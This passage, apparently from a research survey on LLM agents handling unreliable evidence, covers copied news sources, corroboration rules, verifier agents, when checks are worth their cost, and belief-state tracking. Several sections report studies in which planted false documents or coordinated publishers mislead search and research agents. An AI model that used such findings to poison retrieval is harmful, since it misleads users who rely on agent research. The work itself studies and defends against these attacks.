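When systems had only false documents, their correct answers came mostly from memory. GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in this condition, close to its 66% without a search tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, where models seldom know the answers in advance, almost no system answered correctly.

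The half-true condition is a better test of whether agents compare sources. Its true documents all drew on the same evidence, while its false ones were not written to agree with one another, so an agent that searched several times could look for the answer that recurred. This strategy would fail if the false documents also agreed with one another.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between sources is informative when their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Two such sources seldom make the same mistake. If they share an origin, an error there appears in both, so their agreement adds little.

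In the health-check example, where each check is right 90% of the time, the probability that the service is down is 0.5 after the first "down" report. A second "down" report raises that probability to 0.9 if the report is independent of the first, but leaves it unchanged if the report only copies the first.

Now suppose that copying is as likely as not. If the service is down, the second report will also read "down" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the service is up, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After both reports, the probability that the service is down is therefore:

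(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.63

This is lower than 0.7, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.9, because matching reports raise the probability that the second copied the first, from one half to two thirds.

Even a small chance of copying weakens the second report considerably. If c is the probability that it is a copy, it multiplies the odds that the service is down by:

R = (c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

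R is 9 when copying is impossible, 4.8 when c is 0.1, and 1.7 when c is 0.5.

Further agreement can even lower the probability that the service is down. Suppose ten reports all read "down", and the last nine are equally likely to be all copies of the first or all independent. It is then only 0.58, lower than after two reports. Ten independent checks that are each wrong a tenth of the time would probably not all agree, so complete agreement suggests copying.

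Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a labeled sample, most of the copies were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed content. About a fifth were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

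They then tested whether models discount copies. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they could rely only on the reports they were shown. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labeled as one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
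| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies much like confirmations, even when a note stated that all three came from one wire story. For the Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims that carried the note, even true ones, although it accepted 64% of false claims from a single report without the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, since a model counting sources would have treated three labeled copies like one report.

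Other evidence suggests that not every model treats repeated copies of a claim as extra evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetition heavily. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents declared unsupported claims verified in 47 of 60 cases when several linked publishers made them, and in 45 of 60 when one publisher made them in separate reports. The extra publishers made almost no difference, but mainly because agents already accepted most of the claims from one publisher. In more than half of cases, a single document also misled the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

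### Requiring corroboration

The simplest form of cross-checking is to accept a claim only if more than one source supports it. Metales and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated news stream. Half of the true claims had only one source, while each false claim appeared in an original report and ten copies.

Requiring three reports was worse than no filter, because it let in every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones. Requiring two separate sources, with software that groups near-copies together, let in 57% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones. This rule rejected every true claim that had only one source, and it accepted a false claim whenever the software mistook a copy for a new source. The software recognized 92% of the copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Someone spreading a false claim could therefore defeat the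 rule by publishing more copies.

It worked better to have a model judge each claim after reading only one report from each group. Models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer copied lies than when they read every report. phi4's rate fell from 57% to 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63% to 47%. The share of true claims accepted fell by only 0.5 to 4.2 points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepted the first report anyway.

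Software that compared strings of words recognized none of the reworded copies. Metales and colleagues built another detector that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations, and treats a report as a copy if less than 40% of these details are new. It detected 91% of the articles that phi4 had rewritten and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 17% of the articles in which journalists had independently reworked the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also misses more copies when the rewriter invents a few details.

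The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. Before the reports were grouped, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With only one report per group, it accepted 9% of false claims in plain copies, 14% in rewritten copies, and 34% in rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. Comparing texts cannot reveal that two outlets have agreed to publish the same lie in their own words.

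Researchers have also tried prompting agents to corroborate what they retrieve. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found a primary source or independent reliable ones. They also warned it that several sources might be repeating the same unsupported claim. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Shah and Ozgur prompted their agents with similar but shorter advice, and most of the answers were still wrong.

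Such prompts may fall short partly because models don't apply what they know about where evidence comes from. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers on treatments for migraine, asthma and kidney disease. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers reported a new trial. The other was a later analysis of a trial the model had already read about. GPT-5.5 answered correctly every time. But when asked in separate requests to weigh the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts.

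Labeling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine papers from the same trial stopped GPT-5.5 from counting them as separate evidence. On two other medical topics, its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted papers from different trials separately. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which are much smaller, made the error every time even with the labels. The results cover only a few topics, and the method requires someone to know which trial each paper describes. Registration numbers help identify medical trials, but most web pages have nothing comparable.

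### Rating sources by their appearance

Agents already give some weight to how credible a source looks. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents endorsed the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents seemed to come from prestigious institutions and 46.2% when they seemed to come from obscure ones. The rate varied more with format, from 61.0% for documents presented as research papers to 37.5% for those presented as social media posts. The institution had an especially large effect on Gemini Deep Research, whose rate fell from 54% for prestigious institutions to 8% for obscure ones.

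This caution helps when false claims come from doubtful sources, but it can also make an agent reject true claims. Rousseau and colleagues measured this effect with true documents that looked like sensational articles from known fake-news sites. With high reasoning, GPT-5 mini's share of correct answers fell from 63.2% to 33.0%, mostly because it kept searching for something better until it reached the limit. Search-R1 ignored the warning signs and stayed at about 80%, which was possible only because the documents were true.

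Appearance is also easy to imitate, as the false research papers show, but famous names didn't always make false claims more convincing. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to invented outlets, phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76%. When the reports were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, those rates fell to 55% and 50%. Identical text from three rival organizations may have made the models less likely to accept the claims.

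*Whose Facts Win?* (Metales et al., 2026) reports that models prefer institutional sources but can switch to a less credible source if it repeats its claim. An independent list of reliable outlets would be harder to fake than a page's style, but it wouldn't expose an error that several reputable newspapers had taken from the same news agency.

### Second agents and selective checks

A second agent can also check the first one's work. Zhu and colleagues had such an agent review DeerFlow's finished reports, search for evidence on each important claim, and correct or remove unsupported claims. This lowered the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, but required another round of searching.

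Combining this check with the corroboration prompt gave the best results for two of the three models, with rates as low as 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both and 57% or 58% with either one alone, a difference of only four or five reports that may be chance. Still, the check's design is clearly weak because the second agent used the same model as the first and searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

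*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* argues that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less information than one would expect from three separate messages. The paper also found that a model is more likely to adopt another system's error if it already finds that wrong answer plausible. Two copies of one model are likely to find the same wrong answers plausible.

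To save work, an operator might check only the answers on which several agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this works, using simulated votes instead of real agents. Nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.0% of cases. But if in one case in ten the agents share a faulty source that makes each of them wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of all cases.

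A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time reduces the error rate to 7.9% if it checks the votes with a margin of three or less, which are about a quarter of the total. Checking the same number of randomly chosen votes reduces it only to 9.1%.

The ranking reverses if the shared source is slightly more misleading. When it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, checking the close votes leaves an error rate of 10.0%, random checks leave 9.4%, and checking the unanimous votes first leaves 6.7%, the lowest of the policies. In this case 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, because all nine agents are right in only about 13% of ordinary cases (0.8⁹), while all nine are wrong in about 39% of the cases with a faulty source (0.9⁹). To choose between these policies, an operator would need to measure how often the majority is wrong at each vote margin, using a sample of cases with known answers.

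No policy helps much if the verifier relies on the same faulty source as the agents. In the example where that source makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than not checking at all, if the source always misleads the verifier too.

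## Deciding when to look again before acting

An agent that doubts something it has read can act anyway, give up or look again. Active sensing means taking an action mainly for what it will reveal, such as SCAN or MEASURE in the grid game. Looking takes time, money or someone's attention, so the agent has to judge whether the answer could be worth it.

### Testing before planning

InfoSeeker, the agent that Fang and Ke presented in October 2025, tests its assumptions in separate steps before it pursues the goal. It works in rounds:

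1. Diagnose: the model reads the task and the record of its last attempt, and looks for assumptions that could be wrong.
2. Test: it carries out a few actions that only check those assumptions. In the first round, the prompt tells it not to pursue the goal yet.
3. Summarize: a second prompt asks the model what the tests showed.
4. Plan: the model writes a plan based on the summary, and the software carries it out.
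5. Repeat: if the plan fails, the next round starts from the record of that failure.

One task uses a simulated robot arm whose controller adds the same unknown offset to every command. If each movement ends 0.1 short on both axes, an agent that wants to reach (1.0, 2.0) must command (1.1, 2.1). InfoSeeker can find the offset by moving the arm to a few positions and reading where it stops. The agents that Fang and Ke used for comparison revised their plans after each failure but had no separate step for testing the controller.

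Fang and Ke report a gain of 74 percentage points over earlier methods. That figure comes from the robot arm with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table compares InfoSeeker with the best of four other agents on each altered task:

| Altered task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with an offset | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
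| Paint mixing, dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Paint mixing, wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Navigation, reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

InfoSeeker led by an average of 28 percentage points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 with GPT-4o across the six tasks. Every success rate is an even percentage, which suggests 50 attempts per task. If so, GPT-4o's two results with the robot arm are 11 and 6 successes out of 50, a difference that could be due to chance.

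On tasks with several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did worse than an agent that discarded each failed plan and started over. Fang and Ke traced most of InfoSeeker's failures on these tasks to the summaries. The model drew a wrong or irrelevant lesson from its tests and then based its plan on that lesson.

The separate testing step does seem to cause the gains on the other tasks. On the single-stack task, Fang and Ke gave the other agents the same warning that they might have misunderstood the environment, and the best of them succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. Showing an ordinary planner examples of successful InfoSeeker runs didn't help with mislabeled paint, where its success rate fell from 6% to 2%. In another single-stack test, adding only the testing step raised success from 42% to 82%. Adding the summaries as well lowered success to 72% but cut the number of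 actions by about half.

InfoSeeker runs tests in every round, whatever the task. That makes sense in a simulation with a limit of 100 actions, but a deployed agent may have to pay for each test or disturb someone to run it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use an example to show that no score for a memory's reliability can settle whether an agent should check it. An agent saved a customer's address 60 days ago and is about to ship a parcel there. It should confirm the address first if the parcel contains something valuable, but if it contains printed documents, the risk of losing them may be too small to justify checking. The memory is the same in both cases, so its reliability score would be too.

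Their calculation, published in October, uses five quantities:

- p, the probability that the premise (here, the address) is false;
- θ, the loss from acting on a false premise;
- κ, the cost of abstaining;
- r, the probability that a check gives the right answer;
- c, the cost of the check.

Acting on a true premise has no loss. Without a check, the agent should therefore act if pθ is less than κ and abstain otherwise. A check changes the probability that the premise is false to one of two values:

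p⁺ = p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r + p(1 − r)), if the check confirms the premise

p⁻ = pr / ((1 − p)(1 − r) + pr), if the check contradicts it

With p = 0.2, r = 0.9 and κ = 1, the check confirms the premise with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the probability that the premise is false then falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. The check contradicts the premise with probability 0.26, and the probability that the premise is false then rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

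If θ is below κ/p⁻ = 1/0.69, or about 1.4, the agent should act even after a contradiction, because the expected loss from acting is still less than 1. If θ is above κ/p⁺ = 1/0.027, or about 37, the agent should abstain even after a confirmation, because a 2.7% risk of losing θ still gives an expected loss greater than 1. In both cases the agent does the same thing whatever the check returns, so it gains nothing by checking.

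At θ = 5, acting and abstaining without a check both have an expected loss of 1. With a check, the agent acts after a confirmation and abstains after a contradiction. It acts on a false premise with probability 0.02, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and it abstains with probability 0.26, for an expected loss of 0.26. The total is 0.36, so the check pays if c is below 0.64. The same calculation gives these values for other losses:

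| Loss from acting wrongly (θ) | Best choice without a check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | 0 |
| 3 | Act | 0.28 |
| 5 | Either | 0.64 |
| 20 | Abstain | 0.34 |
| 50 | Abstain | 0 |

Checking helps most when acting and abstaining are equally good. The penalty for checking narrows the range where it is worthwhile, so with a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile only for θ between 2 and 32.

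Higher stakes therefore don't always justify a check. The upper limit exists because the check can be wrong. A perfect check would reduce the expected loss by 0.8 at any θ of 5 or more, since a confirmation would remove all the risk. Several imperfect checks can also raise the limit. At θ = 50 one check doesn't help, but two confirmations with independent errors lower the probability that the premise is false to about 0.3%, which is low enough to act on. Using two checks reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.45, before counting the checks themselves. The agent needs the second check only if the first confirms the premise, so this is worthwhile when each check adds less than about 0.32 to the loss.

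An agent can misjudge whether to check by asking how much the check lowers the risk of its planned action. Averaged over the check's two possible results, the probability that the premise is false is 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.2, the same as before the check. If the agent will act regardless of the result, checking can't lower its expected loss.

An agent can also go wrong by valuing information for its own sake. In the example, the check removes about half of the agent's uncertainty (0.36 of 0.72 bits) at every value of θ, but it is worth 0.64 at θ = 5 and nothing at θ = 1 or θ = 50. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, prove that the two measures, uncertainty removed and worth, agree when the task is to state accurate probabilities and the score is logarithmic. For other tasks, their rule is to look only if doing so lowers the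 expected loss of the best decision by more than the loss that looking adds.

### Checking according to the stakes

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, software that examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out. AMV-Guard lists the facts the action depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. It then runs the check with the highest net value, updates its estimates and decides again. If no single check has positive net value, it evaluates pairs of checks. In development tests, evaluating pairs raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

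Wang and colleagues tested whether the stakes affected AMV-Guard's behavior by changing only the size of the possible loss. It checked 0% of actions when the loss was low, 16% when it was medium and 63% when it was high. A version that ignored the loss checked 16% at every level and let harmful actions through in 64% of the high-loss cases, compared with none for AMV-Guard.

The main test used simulated phone tasks in which saved facts had often gone out of date. An agent that never checked carried out a harmful action in 67% of cases. An agent that ran every available check still did so in 24%, mainly because it had no rule for refusing to act when the remaining risk was too high. AMV-Guard and a version that fixed its choice of checks in advance both let no harmful action through, but AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checking.

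Part of this safety comes from acting less often, since AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases. The agent also caused harm in 7% of runs through errors in planning or in understanding the request, which AMV-Guard does not check for. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, AMV-Guard cut harm from 19.5% with no checking to 10.0%, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the phone tasks, AMV-Guard was given the reliability of each check and learned most of the losses from training examples. An operator might have to estimate both.

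*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes a related method in which an agent queries the environment to correct its beliefs before acting. The agent ranks its beliefs by features such as age, uncertainty and importance to the task. Wang and colleagues tested a simplified version that used more resources on checks than AMV-Guard and still let harmful actions through in 49% of the phone cases. Because they adapted the method to their own setting, this result doesn't show how well the original works.

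### Agents that keep looking

In the studies of faulty tools and outdated memories, agents rarely checked enough. Other agents search long after searching has stopped helping.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that could fail by returning irrelevant paragraphs. When asked separately about each result from a failing tool, the models whose judgments they recorded called it useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and usually kept searching until they reached the limit of eight actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When the software made it answer, it was right on 114.

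The basic prompt didn't mention the action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed to carry no penalty. Adding this information mostly changed when the smaller models stopped. They waited until the last permitted action, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches of a failing source without improving their success rate. Agents only partly followed a written stopping rule. A software rule that removed every option except answering after five useless results in a row worked better. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60%, averaged over six conditions ranging from a working source to one that always failed.

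The benchmark gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can't lower the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 170 of its 284 forced answers wrong. A user who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer should have the software end the search but still let the agent abstain.

Agents can also fail to adjust how much they look when the penalty for looking changes. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. In one game, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can guess immediately or look in boxes first, but each look multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1. The model followed the reference strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when it was.

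No agent could reliably follow that strategy without the probabilities, so the low score doesn't show that the model reasoned badly. The 94% score shows that a small model can judge whether looking is worth the lost reward when it is given the probabilities. It also needed to reason first, since it scored 20% with reasoning switched off, even with the probabilities. The reference strategy, as Ding and colleagues describe it, is not quite optimal. It has the agent look whenever no box's probability exceeds γ. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ = 0.6, guessing immediately has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.48 for looking first.

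In more realistic tasks, the agent has to estimate the probabilities. In one task, Ding and colleagues had a model load a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test the format first or run its code and see whether it worked. The model always tested first, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty, and even after training with a reward that penalized both actions. When they also gave it probabilities estimated from the file's name, it sometimes ran the code first. The trained models' average reward rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

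### Looking before a retry

A check can also come too late. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. For example, a payment may go through while its confirmation gets lost. If the agent retries, the customer pays twice, and a check after that can only detect the duplicate payment.

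The paper's remedy is a small program that runs after an uncertain result and before any retry. It looks for the intended outcome, such as a record of the payment, and allows the retry only if it finds none. The paper reports that this makes agents more reliable without any change to the model. The check is easily worth making, because looking up a payment usually takes little effort, a duplicate can be expensive, and the result determines what the agent does next. The timing of the check also matters, because a record that takes a minute to update may not show the payment yet. Proactive perception deals with the same problem on a changing screen.

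### Asking a person

An agent has to ask the user for facts that only the user knows. Each question takes up the user's time, and a common way to limit questions is to have the agent ask only when its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. This rule ignores how much a mistake matters. Suppose a question would raise an agent's chance of being right from 60% to 80%. If a correct answer is worth 1, the question is worth 0.2, and if it is worth 10, the question is worth 2. If the user's time is valued at 0.5 per question, the agent should ask only in the second case, although its confidence is the same in both.

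*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also argues, more generally, that a fixed threshold on how likely the user is to need help is optimal only under special conditions, such as when the value of asking always rises with that probability. A question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published in January, have the model estimate the value of each question q before asking it:

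net value of q = Σᵧ P(y | q, b) · V(bᵧ) − V(b) − c

Here b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief, y is a possible answer, bᵧ is the belief after that answer, and c is the penalty for asking a question. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received that answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

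Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to guess an animal, diagnose an illness, choose a flight and shop from vague requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points when the penalty for asking a question was high. This is a strong result because an operator wouldn't normally know the best threshold in advance. But the method relies on the model's probabilities, which may be inaccurate, and on a penalty per question that someone has to set. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

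It is harder to work out which missing facts matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Questions to Decisions*, using 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. A simulated operator has facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver computes how badly the safest plan could turn out if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. If the same plan is best either way, learning the fact has no value. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it.

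Many of the useful facts are paired with another that sounds equally important but doesn't affect the best plan. In one task, for example, the agent should ask when vehicle 1 has to be back, but vehicle 2's return time doesn't matter to the plan. The table shows the results for each agent's first plan. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan.

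| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't be carried out | Average loss, facts hidden | Average loss, facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could plan well or fairly well when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from not learning them. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they only weakly favored useful information. This preference disappeared on the 17 largest tasks with exact solutions. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

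These tasks are harder than ordinary work in one way, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. Asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably respond by mentioning the driver who has to leave early. The test is also easier in one way, because the agents knew that their first plan would count and that they should ask questions before making it. A prompt in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) goes further and states that the initial facts are insufficient. Neither test measures how often an agent would notice by itself that something was missing.

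People also leave out corrections more often than simulated users do. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated operator to reply more like the participants. An agent that relies on the user to explain what is wrong with a plan may do worse with real people than tests with a standard simulated user suggest.

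### When looking removes an option

In all these examples, looking has a downside but leaves the agent's other choices open. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, November 2026) tested whether agents notice when looking removes one of their choices. The agent can read records about the past and then travel back in time once to change something. It cannot change any fact it has read, so reading a record can prevent the change it needs to make.

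In one story, a dance troupe can perform only if a dragon head was loaded onto its van, and there is a 30% chance that it was. The agent can guarantee success by going back and loading the head itself. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, and the agent can then no longer load it. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%, so an exact solver gives that step a regret of 0.7.

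This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which applies only if looking leaves the available actions unchanged. When Zhang changed the rule so that reading only informed the agent, the same photo did no harm.

In 30 of the 60 worlds, one record is a trap that the best policy leaves unread. The table shows how often each model read it, with 360 attempts in each condition:

| Model | Rule only | One reminder in the rule | Same reminder on every record | Note on what each record locks | Success, rule only |
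|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 45% |

The best possible policy succeeded in 91% of the same cases. The reminder said only that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Placed on every record, it worked about as well as notes naming the exact fact each record would lock. So Haiku, Luna and Sonnet could work out what a record would lock, but often didn't unless something beside the record prompted them. They also kept reading the records they needed, so the reminder didn't simply make them read less. Nothing helped GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

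In another story, Haiku calculated that acting immediately would succeed with probability 0.6. It also identified that an unfavorable photo would make the task impossible, and it had the photo's probability of being favorable, only 0.3. It read the photo without comparing the two probabilities.

Some ordinary observations also have consequences, as they do in the time-travel experiment. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. The experiment could be easier than these cases because its prompt states the rule, whereas a real tool may not mention that reading has any effect. It could also be harder, because models have probably read a lot about read receipts but very little about this version of time travel.

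The exact rates also depend on how the rule is worded. When Zhang rephrased it without changing its meaning, Sonnet's rate rose from 56% to 77% and Luna's fell from 39% to 25%. A language model drafted the stories, copies of the same model checked them, and no people have validated them yet.

Zhang suggests that developers might put a warning in each tool's description instead of once in the agent's general instructions. He hasn't tested this with real tools, and he cites another benchmark in which notes in the tools' documentation about side effects made no measurable difference.

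## Keeping an explicit estimate of the hidden state

Calculating whether to look again requires a probability, such as a 20% chance that a saved address is wrong. An ordinary LLM agent doesn't store this probability and has to work out what its transcript implies again at every step. Several systems from 2026 keep a separate record of what the agent knows and what remains uncertain, and update it after each observation. They differ mainly in what updates the record: a program that applies Bayes' rule, a world model that the agent can query, or the language model itself.

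### A program that does the arithmetic

In the Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder presented in September 2026, the language model only chooses actions. The engine needs a complete POMDP model of the task, including how likely each observation is in each state. After every step, a program applies the Bayes update for the last action and observation, then writes a table of the states and their probabilities. The language model sees this table and a fixed description of the task, but never the transcript, and replies with one action.

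If the POMDP model is correct, the paper's theorems guarantee the following:

- An agent that reads only the belief can in principle earn as much as one that reads the whole history.
- Two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt, so the language model chooses each action with the same probability after both.
- If two states are equally easy to reach and no observation can tell them apart, the program never comes to favor one of them.

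The theorems show that hiding the transcript from the language model removes nothing it needs to choose well, but they don't guarantee that it will. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that if the POMDP model is wrong, "none of the guarantees survive".

The engine was tested with GPT-4o on a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 and correctly indicates the safe door 85% of the time. The agent starts with one such reading. Opening the indicated door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If the second reading agrees, the probability that the indicated door is safe rises to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening it rises to 6.7.

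| What GPT-4o read | Right door | Listens per game | Average return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Latest observation and its own summary in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Exact probabilities from the engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) |

A player that opens a door only when one side leads by two readings would listen about 1.7 more times and be right 97% of the time. GPT-4o came close to this with exact probabilities, while the other two agents opened a door immediately in every game. The difference in success is less certain than the difference in behavior. If the agents were equally good, a gap of at least six games would appear in about one in eleven such experiments. In a second run with the same settings, the agent with the engine chose the right door in only 21 of 25 games.

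The second test simulated an attack on a network of six computers. Each computer was either vulnerable or protected, and scans were sometimes wrong. The average returns were −5.4 with only the latest observation, −2.8 with the engine, and 7.9 with the summary in words, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test agents that read their whole transcript, but left them out to save money. The results therefore compare the engine with agents that have little or no memory, and don't test the paper's main argument that a belief works better than a transcript.

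### A belief that the agent can query

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, and agents usually use one to simulate an action before taking it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that these simulations can hide uncertainty about the present. For example, every simulation of a car changing lanes may show an empty lane, even though nobody has checked the blind spot.

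Their system, published in September, also lets the agent ask about the current state. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the agent can ask where the spray bottle is and get a ranked list such as "cabinet 1 (0.14), cabinet 2 (0.14)". The agent decides when to ask, and asking doesn't use up a step. Unlike the Belief-State Engine, the system leaves the transcript in place.

The researchers supplied accurate beliefs by hand instead of having the system learn them. In ALFWorld, the starting belief gives equal probability to every place where the game's rules can put the object. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, a program sets that place's probability to zero and scales up the rest.

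Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments) and BabyAI (moving around a grid with a limited view). The baseline agents worked from their transcripts. The full system, which combines belief queries with a check for invalid actions, improved on the baseline in every case. The main results are curves of reward against steps taken. Sonnet already solved most ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks, so the system mainly made it a little faster on those. It gained much more on BabyAI.

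Two further comparisons help explain the gains. Agents that could ask only about things they had already seen did worse than agents that could also ask where an unseen object might be. In a version of ALFWorld where objects turned up in some places more often than others, agents with a list of possible places but no probabilities eventually succeeded about as often as agents with the full belief, though the probabilities helped agents finish sooner.

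However, the belief also contained information that the baseline agents lacked. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, which is where the egg was hidden at the start. Without belief queries, Sonnet ran out of steps while searching places including shelves and drawers, where eggs never appear in the game. The belief queries gave it a list that excluded those places. Part of the gain therefore comes from knowing the game's rules. Putting the same rules in the baseline agent's prompt would show how much the belief itself adds.

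### Records that the language model writes

Few real tasks come with a list of states or a set of rules. In the remaining designs, the language model selects what to record, so nobody has to specify probabilities beforehand. The resulting "belief" is often not a probability distribution.

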